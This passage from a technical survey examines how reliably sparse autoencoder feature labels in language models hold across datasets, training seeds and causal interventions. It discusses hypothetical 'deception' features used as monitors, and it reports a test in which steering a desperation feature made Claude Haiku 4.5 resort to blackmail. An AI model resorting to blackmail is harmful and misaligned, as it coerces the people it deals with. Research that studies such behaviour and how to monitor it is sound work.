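- equations, some of which contained a variable with no stated value;
- questions about the age of a named person, who might or might not be a celebrity.

At layer 31, several features did well on the equations, and a few did well on the short passages or the celebrities, but all did badly on the yes-or-no questions. The probe's results were just as uneven, and it did badly on the celebrities. Combining several features was more accurate than using the best single feature on SQuAD, but not on the other datasets.

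The results at layer 20 were worse, but a closer look found good features there for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities. The usual search procedure, run on SQuAD, had picked different ones. It is encouraging for SAEs that the dictionary contained useful features, but a feature picked on one dataset may not deserve the label "answerable question". Finding a good feature for each dataset also doesn't show that any single feature works well on all of them.

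Some of the drop may have come from the threshold. Heindrich and colleagues fitted each feature's scale and threshold on the original dataset and reused them on the others. If a feature is generally more active on equations than on prose, the old threshold will misclassify equations even when the feature ranks them correctly.

Anthropic's early examples were more favourable. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to pictures and fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It was the most active feature on average in each language. Features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport also responded to relevant pictures. Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret, and reported trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its label. The examples show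 that a feature can respond to inputs well beyond the text used to train the SAE, but they don't include a miss rate for pictures or for any language.

Tests of the feature for code errors show how to find a feature's scope by changing one thing at a time to rule out rival labels. The feature fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python program, but also on the same mistake in C and Scheme, which rules out the label "errors in Python". It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence giving directions, so it isn't a general detector of typing mistakes. It also fired on division by zero, so "misspellings in code" is too narrow. Templeton and colleagues still suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error, so this one could miss them.

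### Matching features between dictionaries

The training of an SAE starts from random numbers, and a setting called the seed determines which ones. Two SAEs with different seeds will list their features in different orders even if the features are the same. Comparing them therefore requires a way to match features, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

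Here $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the directions of two features, and $\|\mathbf{u}\|$ is the length of $\mathbf{u}$. The result is 1 if $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm to match every feature in one dictionary with its own partner in the other, making the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the features' decoder directions and once with the encoder weights that determine when each feature fires. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each matching.

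Two features matched at a similarity of 0.7 can still differ noticeably, because their directions are about 45 degrees apart. But they are very unlikely to match by chance. In Pythia 160M, whose activations are lists of 768 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Of about 33,000 features, 42 per cent were shared. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in an average dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30 per cent of their features.

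Features without a counterpart in the other dictionary can still have good labels. One label, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.865. Its feature was paired with one in the other dictionary that had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about single characters inside longer words. Shared features had higher scores on average, but a high score for one label does not guarantee that its feature would appear in another dictionary.

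The share of features that reappear depends heavily on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those that allow more features to be active at once, and more overlap after longer training. Older types of SAE that penalize feature activity were more stable than TopK SAEs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia 70M, a very small model (*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). About 64 per cent of features reappeared in both other dictionaries when 64 features could be active at once, and 56 per cent when 128 could. The share fell to 3 per cent with 256 active features, half the length of the model's activations.

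At the other extreme, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained an SAE with only 15 features on sentence-averaged activations from a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3 per cent) had a match above 0.7. This shows that SAE features don't have to depend on the seed. But 15 features can only describe broad types of reasoning step. Large dictionaries might contain a separate feature for bluffing, but some of their features appear with one seed and not another.

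Two features can be partners without being the same feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. In one SAE design for Gemma 2 2B, the encoder and decoder agreed on a partner for 67 per cent of features at 5 million tokens, but only 2 per cent of features also passed the 0.7 threshold. At 50 million tokens, 29 per cent met both conditions. In one pair of partners with middling similarity, one feature's label was about medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

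Agreement on a partner may be especially weak evidence in this study. In two of the three published examples, the partners occupy the same numbered position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had started from the same random values. If they did, even features that ended up quite different could be matched by what remains of their common starting point. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for all of its SAEs, so similar features in neighbouring layers there are also weaker evidence than they seem.

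### Why features fail to reappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}$$

$X_i$ is the number of other SAEs, out of $N = 95$, that contain a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 to feature $i$. The average of $X_i/N$ was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Most appeared in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

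The features that seldom reappeared also seemed to matter less. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels were much more likely to mention fragments of words. Removing them from the SAE's reconstruction did little harm to the model's next-token predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about missing an important part of the model, but averaging over ordinary text could hide the effect of a feature that matters only in rare situations. Barez and colleagues say in their survey that rare and context-specific features tend to vary most between seeds, and some safety-relevant features are likely to be both.

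A feature can also disappear when the information it carried does not. Suppose that one SAE has three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

The features within each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Yet the highest similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 2/3, below the 0.7 threshold, so no feature counts as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in their SAEs. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every dictionary.

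If a model handled deception in such a region, one SAE might divide it into bluffing, fraud and cover stories, and another might divide it differently. Each label could be accurate for its own dictionary, but only the first SAE would support the claim that the model has a separate feature for bluffing. Researchers could more safely claim that the model reserves a region for deception, provided the region itself recurred across dictionaries. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a set of SAE features as one valid approximate way to divide up a model's activations.

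Training several SAEs is expensive, and users of public dictionaries often have only one, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single dictionary which features would reappear in others. They used six statistics, including how often a feature fires and how similar it is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. With 64 active features, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. Unexpectedly, features with close neighbours were more likely to reappear. The study excluded features that reappeared in only one of the two other dictionaries, so prediction would be harder in practice. The method also needs adjusting for each family of models. A predictor fitted on Pythia did somewhat worse than chance on GPT-2's features, with an AUROC of 0.414, but adjusting it raised this to 0.772.

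Lim and colleagues also compared the activations of matched features on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation. A label can therefore probably be reused for a closely matched feature in a new dictionary, though the threshold and error rates would need to be measured again.

### Narrow features and noisy measurements

When a feature stays silent on a text where its label seems to apply, there are several possible reasons. They call for different responses.

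| Reason for the silence | What one would see | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is narrow | Misses concentrate in a group of texts, such as Cyrillic, and do so again on new samples | Restrict the scope or find another feature |
| The label is wrong or incomplete | The concept is missing from many of the "missed" texts | Rewrite the label and test it again |
| Another feature takes over | The concept can still be read from the activations, and a related feature fires | Watch both features |
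| The response is weak | The feature comes close to its threshold without reaching it | Try a lower threshold and count false alarms again |
| The sample is too small | The pattern changes or disappears with more texts | Collect more texts |

A feature gives the same activation every time it is run on the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so random error in its measured firing rate comes from the choice of texts. Suppose a "deception" feature fires on 18 of 20 deceptive texts in English and 13 of 20 in Serbian. The difference is 25 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 50, so the feature might work just as well in Serbian. If it fires on 180 of 200 English texts and 130 of 200 Serbian ones, the interval is about 17 to 33 points, and the gap is almost certainly real.

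Karne's results support claims about features in general, but not about particular ones. At layer 53 there were 1,392 pairs from 555 features, or about two and a half sentences per feature. The average gap between Latin and Cyrillic is well established, but the "Olympic athletes" feature can't be called narrow because it failed to activate on one sentence.

A JumpReLU SAE outputs zero for any value below a feature's threshold, so a weak response can look like no response. The value before the threshold step distinguishes the two. In Karne's data for layer 31, features that fired had a median value of 1.67 times the threshold, and only about 12 per cent were within a tenth of it. Borderline values therefore explain few of the hits, but Karne does not give the pre-threshold values for the misses.

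Barez and colleagues suggest training a probe for the same concept to check whether another feature has taken over. If the probe responds strongly to a text while the original feature is inactive, and another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe, that feature has probably taken over for that text. The probe also needs testing on the new language or text type, because the probes for answerable questions were no more reliable than the features.

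### Stating a label's scope

A feature label that people will rely on should therefore come with a scope that gives the model, layer, languages, text types and threshold. The scope also has to identify the exact SAE, because feature numbers don't carry over to a retrained one. It should also specify how the activations in a text are combined into one result, since "active on the last token" and "active anywhere" can give very different miss rates.

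For a hypothetical feature, the statement might be: "This feature, from a 16,384-feature SAE at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, is labeled 'deception in chat replies'. It counts as firing when its highest activation in the reply is above 500. It fires on 180 of 200 deceptive replies in English and 130 of 200 in Serbian Latin. It has not been tested on Serbian Cyrillic, computer code or pictures. It was found in four of five retrained SAEs." The statement would also have to include a false-alarm rate for each language.

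The statement should list the untested groups because readers will otherwise tend to assume that the label covers them. If Serbian Cyrillic is listed as untested, an engineer who wants to monitor text in that script knows to collect some examples first. The result for retrained SAEs matters mainly for claims about the model. A feature found in only one of five SAEs could still be a good detector for as long as the monitor uses that SAE.

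## Intervention tests of what a feature does

Scores, counterexamples and stability checks all show when a feature fires. To find out what a feature does to a model's output, researchers have to change the feature and run the model again. Features that look alike by every other measure can affect the output quite differently when changed.

### How to change a feature

The experimenter runs the model on a prompt up to the layer where the SAE sits, and the SAE's encoder computes the feature's activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$. The experimenter then picks a new value $f_i'$ and moves the model's activation along the feature's direction by the difference:

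$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(f_i' - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

The experimenter runs the rest of the model from $\mathbf{x}'$ and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. Ablation sets $f_i'$ to zero. Amplification raises it, for instance to twice its original value. Suppose the model's activation is just two numbers, (5, 2), and the feature has an activation of 4 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablation changes (5, 2) to (2.6, −1.2), and doubling the feature's activation changes it to (7.4, 5.2).

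Doubling does nothing where the feature is silent, because twice zero is zero. To see what the feature does in other texts, experimenters add a fixed amount of its direction instead, and most steering works this way. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, m_i \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

where $m_i$ is a scale such as the feature's maximum activation. With that choice, $\alpha = 1$ adds as much as the feature's own peak.

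Some experimenters change the feature in the SAE's reconstruction and use the result to replace the model's activation. As the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out, this also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so part of the effect may be unrelated to the feature. Experimenters can measure that part with a null edit, which inserts the reconstruction without changing any feature.

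### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

If ablating a "deception" feature stops the model from lying, the feature is necessary for lying. If increasing its activation in an honest conversation makes the model lie, the feature is sufficient. If the model's other behaviour stays the same, the effect is specific. A feature can have any of these properties without the others.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested whether GPT-2 needs particular features to do a simple task. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on 2,000 such prompts and found features that fired strongly when one particular name was the right answer. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for that name by about 0.7 logits, out of about 3.8. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model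 computes the probability of each next token.) The model's output hardly changed on prompts with other answers, so the effect was specific. But the model still got 98 per cent of prompts right when 15 such features were ablated at once.

Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it, and that the network has redundant pathways. The first conclusion seems safe, but the redundancy seems less certain because the 15 features corresponded to different names, and probably only one or two of them mattered for any given prompt.

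Whether a feature is necessary can also depend on the SAE. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. They ablated these features at every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE, and the logit for the word fell significantly in 178 of 208 layers. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its old rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Features from another family on the same base model did not show this redundancy. So a model may still depend on the information a feature carries even when ablating the feature has little effect, because other directions can carry that information too.

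For specificity, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a ratio:

$$\text{ablation specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the target output}}{\text{average absolute change in every other output}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the ablation damaged everything about equally. The paper applies this ratio to a toy model whose true features are known. In a real language model, researchers must choose which outputs count as "other", and they will miss any side effect outside that list.

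### Controls

Almost any large enough push will change what a language model writes, so an experimenter needs to know what would have happened with some other feature. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) makes this comparison for SAE features in small Pythia models. Each feature's "concept" was the next token most over-represented where the feature fired. The test was whether ablating the feature made that token harder to predict than others:

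$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{SE}}$$

Here $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction loss at places where the concept comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passed if $S$ exceeded 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. Its controls were same-layer features for other concepts, with similar firing rates and strengths.

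Of 405 features with strong statistical links to their concepts, 45 per cent passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of the controls. A strong link therefore made a feature more likely to pass but did not guarantee it. When features were forced on where they were normally inactive, 65 per cent passed, and 70 per cent passed at least one of the two tests.

A failure is hard to interpret without a positive control, meaning an intervention that ought to work. The same study built directions from the gradient of the concept token's logit, the direction in which a small change raises that logit fastest. In the two Pythia-160M settings, 90 per cent of these directions passed the ablation test, compared with 40 per cent of the features. In the two Pythia-410M settings, ablating the gradient directions often had the wrong relative effect, so a feature's failure there is weak evidence against it. Even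 the 90 per cent figure probably overstates the test's sensitivity to ordinary features, since few of them will affect one token's logit as directly as the gradient directions do.

Intervention tests also need to use several steering strengths. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a Gemma 2 feature that activates on the word "primary". At low and medium strength, steering with it left the continuation of "She saw" fluent and unrelated to the word. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, which promotes "hair", produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair at the right strength and "hair hair hair" above it. Testing only the highest strength would have produced related words in both cases.

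Very strong amplification can make a model behave in ways it never does on its own, so the tests should include activation levels that the feature reaches on natural text. One way to get such a level is to copy the feature's value from another real prompt, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons.

### Twenty-two candidates for a translation feature

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these controls to features for starting a translation. Wu and colleagues had found such features in Gemma 2 using English prompts and source texts. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search in four settings with progressively less English, the last being Chinese-to-Japanese translation with Chinese instructions.

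The search kept a feature if it fired often and strongly at certain points in the prompt, such as just before the source text, and if ablating it moved the model's internal state in a consistent direction. In Gemma 2 2B, between 42 and 83 features passed in each setting, and 22 passed in all four. In Gemma 3 4B, 22 features also passed in all four. Judged by their stability across languages, these features would be excellent candidates for the label "translation".

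The researchers then ablated or doubled each feature at the last token of the prompt, on 862 examples they had not used in the search. They measured translation quality with COMET, a model trained to score translations. Without these changes, Gemma 2 scored between 63 and 68. The table shows the change in COMET for three Gemma 2 features, labeled by layer and number.

| Feature | Intervention | English to Chinese, English prompt | Chinese to English, Chinese prompt | Chinese to Japanese, Chinese prompt | Chinese to Japanese, English prompt |
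|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (L10, 5717) | Doubled | +4.61 | +2.33 | +5.22 | +3.66 |
| | Ablated | −5.85 | −0.49 | −3.96 | −4.79 |
| (L11, 3151) | Doubled | −1.96 | −0.18 | −1.60 | −0.09 |
| | Ablated | +1.01 | +0.19 | +1.00 | +0.24 |
| (L25, 348) | Doubled | −1.96 | −19.72 | −4.52 | −8.70 |
| | Ablated | −8.82 | +2.96 | −8.74 | −12.07 |

(L10, 5717) is the only feature for which doubling helps and ablation hurts in all four settings. The effects of (L11, 3151) are small and in the wrong direction. Ablating the third feature, (L25, 348), does more damage than ablating (L10, 5717) in three of the settings, so a study that only ablated features could have reported it as the most important of the 22. But doubling it also does damage, which suggests that the model simply works badly when this feature is far from its usual value.

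In Gemma 3, the feature with the expected pattern is (L20, 2456), though it stands out less than its counterpart in Gemma 2. By the study's figures, six of the other 21 features also have the expected sign in all eight measurements. Their effects are mostly well under one point, whereas ablating (L20, 2456) causes losses of 3.3 to 4.2 points. The claim that only one feature works is therefore based on effect size in Gemma 3, and on both size and direction in Gemma 2.

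Nguyen and colleagues then tested the two features in 23 settings covering six languages. In Gemma 2, doubling the feature's activation improved translation by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and ablating the feature made translation worse, in every setting. The same held for Gemma 3's feature except in translation from Arabic to English with Arabic prompts, where neither intervention had a significant effect. When they varied the activation in the four original settings, the benefit usually peaked at two to three times the normal level, then levelled off or reversed.

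To check specificity, they doubled Gemma 2's feature during summarisation and name tagging in several languages. Scores changed by no more than about 0.02. This is good evidence against a general improvement in handling foreign languages, but poor evidence that the feature does no harm elsewhere, because many scores were close to zero before the doubling and had little room to fall. The Arabic summarisation score, for example, was 0.007 out of 1. The feature may also have been inactive on some of these prompts, in which case doubling it had no effect.

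The outputs suggest that "starts a translation" is a more precise label than "translation quality". When asked to translate English into Chinese, Gemma 2 normally failed to produce Chinese 36 per cent of the time. Doubling the feature reduced this to 22 per cent, while ablating it raised it to 53 per cent, with the model often commenting on the text in English instead. The feature isn't strictly necessary, since the model still answered in Chinese almost half the time without it.

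### Interpretability scores and steering

The 22 candidates came from a search based mostly on activations. Automatic scores depend on activations too, and they also turn out to be a weak guide to steering. In their study, Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs: five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three language models. They gave each SAE an interpretability score, which was its labels' average detection score, and a steering score. For steering, a judge rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for containing the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and the score was the harmonic mean:

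$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so an SAE gets no credit for producing "hair hair hair".

To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of SAEs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was $\tau$ = 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs ($\tau$ = 0.54) and absent among those with several hundred active features per token.

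The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities, which roughly doubled the steering scores. Interpretability had no clear relation to the size of this improvement ($\tau$ = −0.07). They took this as a sign that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering features. That doesn't quite follow, because the correlation is with percentage improvement, and an SAE that already steered well has less room to improve. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't measure how well one label's score predicts what that feature will do, though there is little reason to expect a stronger relation there.

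### Labels written from outputs

An explainer that is given only the passages where a feature fires has no direct evidence of the feature's effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, therefore gave the explainer information about outputs. One of their methods, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into logits, and lists the tokens that score highest and lowest, without intervening on the model. The other, TokenChange, intervenes by amplifying the feature on 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

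The labels were tested in two ways. In the input test, a model wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five that didn't, and the label passed if the feature was more active on average on the fitting ones. In the output test, the feature and two random features were amplified separately, and a judge had to pick which of the three resulting sets of text matched the label. All three features were amplified to change the next-token probabilities by the same amount, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. This rules out the judge simply picking the most distorted text.

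Among the single methods, labels from top-activating examples did best on the input test but usually did worst on the output test. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2, the judge matched 49 per cent of these labels correctly on the output test, compared with 57 per cent for VocabProj and 55 per cent for TokenChange. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Labels that combined all three kinds of information generally did best on both tests.

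A feature's input and output labels can also complement each other. One feature fires on passages about business competition and promotes words about war, so it seems to be about trade wars and bidding wars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23 they described different but compatible aspects of the feature, for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for 13 they had no clear connection. The labels would presumably match less often for features whose labels had failed a test.

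Output labels can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, and they may miss what an early-layer feature does if it works mainly through later features rather than by promoting words. Arad and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2. In the first half of the model, features tended to fire on the same words that their directions promote, but amplifying them had little effect on the output. In the last third, amplification had clear effects, but the features no longer fired on the words they promoted. Few features both fired on the words they promoted and clearly affected the output when amplified.

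### Predicting effects without intervening on everything

In Munigety's study, selectivity was a poor guide to which features matter, though it is the most obvious quick way to choose among millions of them. For each of the ten most selective name features, Munigety divided the average activation when the name was the right answer by the average when it was the wrong one. This ratio had a correlation of −0.56 with the effect of ablating the feature. The feature for "Sid" had a ratio of 322 and an effect of 0.34 logits, while the one for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16 logits.

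With ten features, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.88 to +0.11. The correlation also depends heavily on "Sid" and "Eve", and weakens to about −0.24 without them. The data don't support the habit of treating the most selective feature as the most important, though they also don't establish that very selective features matter less.

Munigety also tested changes to the sentence structure, such as "it was Tom who handed a book to". The features still fired at nearly their usual strength, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A feature can therefore keep its firing pattern in a new context but lose much of its effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) lists earlier work in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs.

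In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a May 2026 note from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner look at what a feature connects to. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that also models how features in one layer affect those in later layers. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two features about green fired on the same word of the prompt. Both had similar top-activating examples and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature feeds into features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web pages. When the question was "What is the hex value of green?", suppressing it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

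To test whether this generalises, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features in which only one affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information. In the table, a score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would give 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
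| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did barely better than guessing when given the information most labels are based on. The groups were chosen to be difficult, so this isn't typical of all features. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. Downstream features did help, and the note gives one example from safety work. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Only steering with that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it normally refuses.

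The geometry of the dictionary takes even less compute to measure. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer with a feature to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with close neighbours in the dictionary needed less steering. The rank correlation was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B at one layer, but only about −0.2 to −0.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with a feature that has close neighbours also pushes along the neighbours' directions. If so, the features that are easiest to steer with may be the least specific, but the study did not measure side effects.

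The best predictor requires access to the model's gradients. If $F$ is the output of interest, such as the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, then for a small change

$$F(\mathbf{x}') - F(\mathbf{x}) \approx (\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{x}) \cdot \nabla F(\mathbf{x})$$

The gradient $\nabla F(\mathbf{x})$ measures how fast $F$ changes as each number in the activation changes. One backward pass through the model computes it, and it can then be used to estimate the effect of ablating any feature on that prompt. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this on four combinations of model and SAE. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down 91 to 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe fitted to activations and outputs was right only 17 to 35 per cent of the time,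 which is worse than chance, probably because it used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that were inactive there.

A gradient is reliable only for small changes, and it has to be computed for each prompt. It can help narrow down which features to test by intervention, but it can't replace those tests.

### Whether an effect identifies a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that even a well-controlled ablation test doesn't establish the causal claim that papers usually draw from it. The test measures what happens when a feature is changed. To conclude that the feature is the mechanism behind a behaviour, one must also assume that the SAE has found the model's own directions, that the feature doesn't consist of simpler parts, that it stands for a single concept and that the dictionary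 contains everything relevant.

The rotated dictionaries described earlier show that the first assumption is a problem. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the first of three numbers in an activation, but the SAE has learned the direction $\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1)$. On the activation (3, 0, 0), this feature has the value 2. Ablating it lowers the first number from 3 to 5/3, which changes the behaviour even though the model does not use the feature's direction as a unit. Ablating any other direction that overlaps with the first number would also change it.

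Lin and Liu checked whether papers state such assumptions. Of ten well-known papers, including those by Bricken, Templeton and Huang and their colleagues, none had a section on the assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers presented a validation measure as causal support without separating the two, and three more did so partially. In a second audit of 30 papers, two people found no dedicated sections. They counted 19 or 26 papers that presented validation as causal support, depending on how their disagreements were settled.

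The second audit provides limited evidence because its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed any section on assumptions in the papers themselves. They agreed only moderately about which papers made the substitution (Cohen's κ = 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The ten-paper audit included a search of the main texts, but it had only one coder and a hand-picked sample.

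Lin and Liu borrow their standard from econometrics, but interpretability researchers can change one thing in a model and rerun it, whereas economists need assumptions to estimate a causal effect because they can't do the same with history. Guo and colleagues prove that recorded activations and outputs generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention. For example, if two features always have equal activations in natural text, no amount of such text will show which one the output depends on. An experimenter with access to the model can find out by ablating each feature in turn. The claim "setting this feature to zero on these prompts lowers the score by five points" therefore needs no assumption about whether the SAE found the right directions.

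The reply works only for claims of that modest kind. "The model uses this feature to represent deception" is a stronger claim, and Lin and Liu seem to be right that an author should say what it rests on. Their proposal is mild. They ask authors to say whether the claim is causal, list the assumptions, test or at least stress one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They exempt papers that avoid causal language.

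Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* offers a more practical answer. The researcher registers a prediction before generating the test data, intervenes at several strengths with controls, and then checks whether the claim holds in new conditions without retuning. In a trial on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet thresholds fixed in advance. This high rejection rate gives some reason to trust the hypotheses that pass. Nobody yet knows how well the procedure would work on SAE features in a large model.

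### Claims about firing and claims about output

Interventions bear directly on the last two of the five claims that a label can imply. Amplifying a feature at several doses, with matched random features as controls, can show that raising it pushes the output in the direction the label suggests. Ablating the feature at natural activation levels can show that the model's behaviour depends on the information it carries. Both results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested, given how much Munigety's effects shrank when the wording changed. The further claim that the model computes with the named concept also requires the assumptions that Lin and Liu list.

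The first three claims are about when the feature fires, and even a perfect steering result can't confirm them, because the steering formula contains the feature's direction but not the encoder weights that determine when it fires. Replacing those weights with random ones would make the feature fire on completely different text, but adding the same amount of its direction would still produce exactly the same output. In one real case, steering with the "hair" feature produces sentences about hair, but none of the tokens on which it fires most strongly are among the hair-related words it promotes.

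Ablation involves the encoder, because ablating a feature changes nothing where the feature is inactive. An effect therefore shows that the feature was active on that prompt, which the experimenter could have read directly, but it doesn't show what in the prompt activated it. The interventions on (L10, 5717) are good evidence that it helps Gemma 2 start translating. They don't show how many translation requests it misses or whether it also activates on, say, questions about grammar. Finding out requires counting its activations on both kinds of text.

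## Agreement between human judges, and between humans and models

Working out how often a feature is right or wrong requires someone to decide which texts contain the concept. In most of the experiments so far, a language model made that decision. Researchers usually defend this by showing that the model agrees with people, or that people agree with one another, but "human agreement" can answer three different questions:

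- Do people see the same pattern in the texts that activate a feature?
- Do they accept the same label for it?
- Does a model scorer judge as they do?

Agreement in one respect does not guarantee agreement in another. Two people may see the same pattern in a set of passages, but one calls it "deception" and the other "stories about con artists". Both may also accept a label that a model applies far more loosely than they would.

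### Raw agreement, kappa and correlation

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It can be high by chance. If two judges each call a random 5 per cent of texts deceptive, they will still agree on about 90 per cent of the texts, because both call most of them honest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge gave the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

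When judges give scores instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers often report the correlation between their scores. As with simulation scores, correlation here measures only how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a model scores every feature 20 points below a person, the correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) give enough figures in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* to calculate kappa. They searched an 8-billion-parameter model for SAE features that control personality traits, such as extraversion. They steered the model with each of 723 candidate features at several strengths, and judges decided whether the answers were coherent and shifted clearly along the trait. One judge was a language model, Qwen3-235B. The others were three psychologists, who judged separately and then discussed their disagreements until they reached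 a consensus.

| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected | Total |
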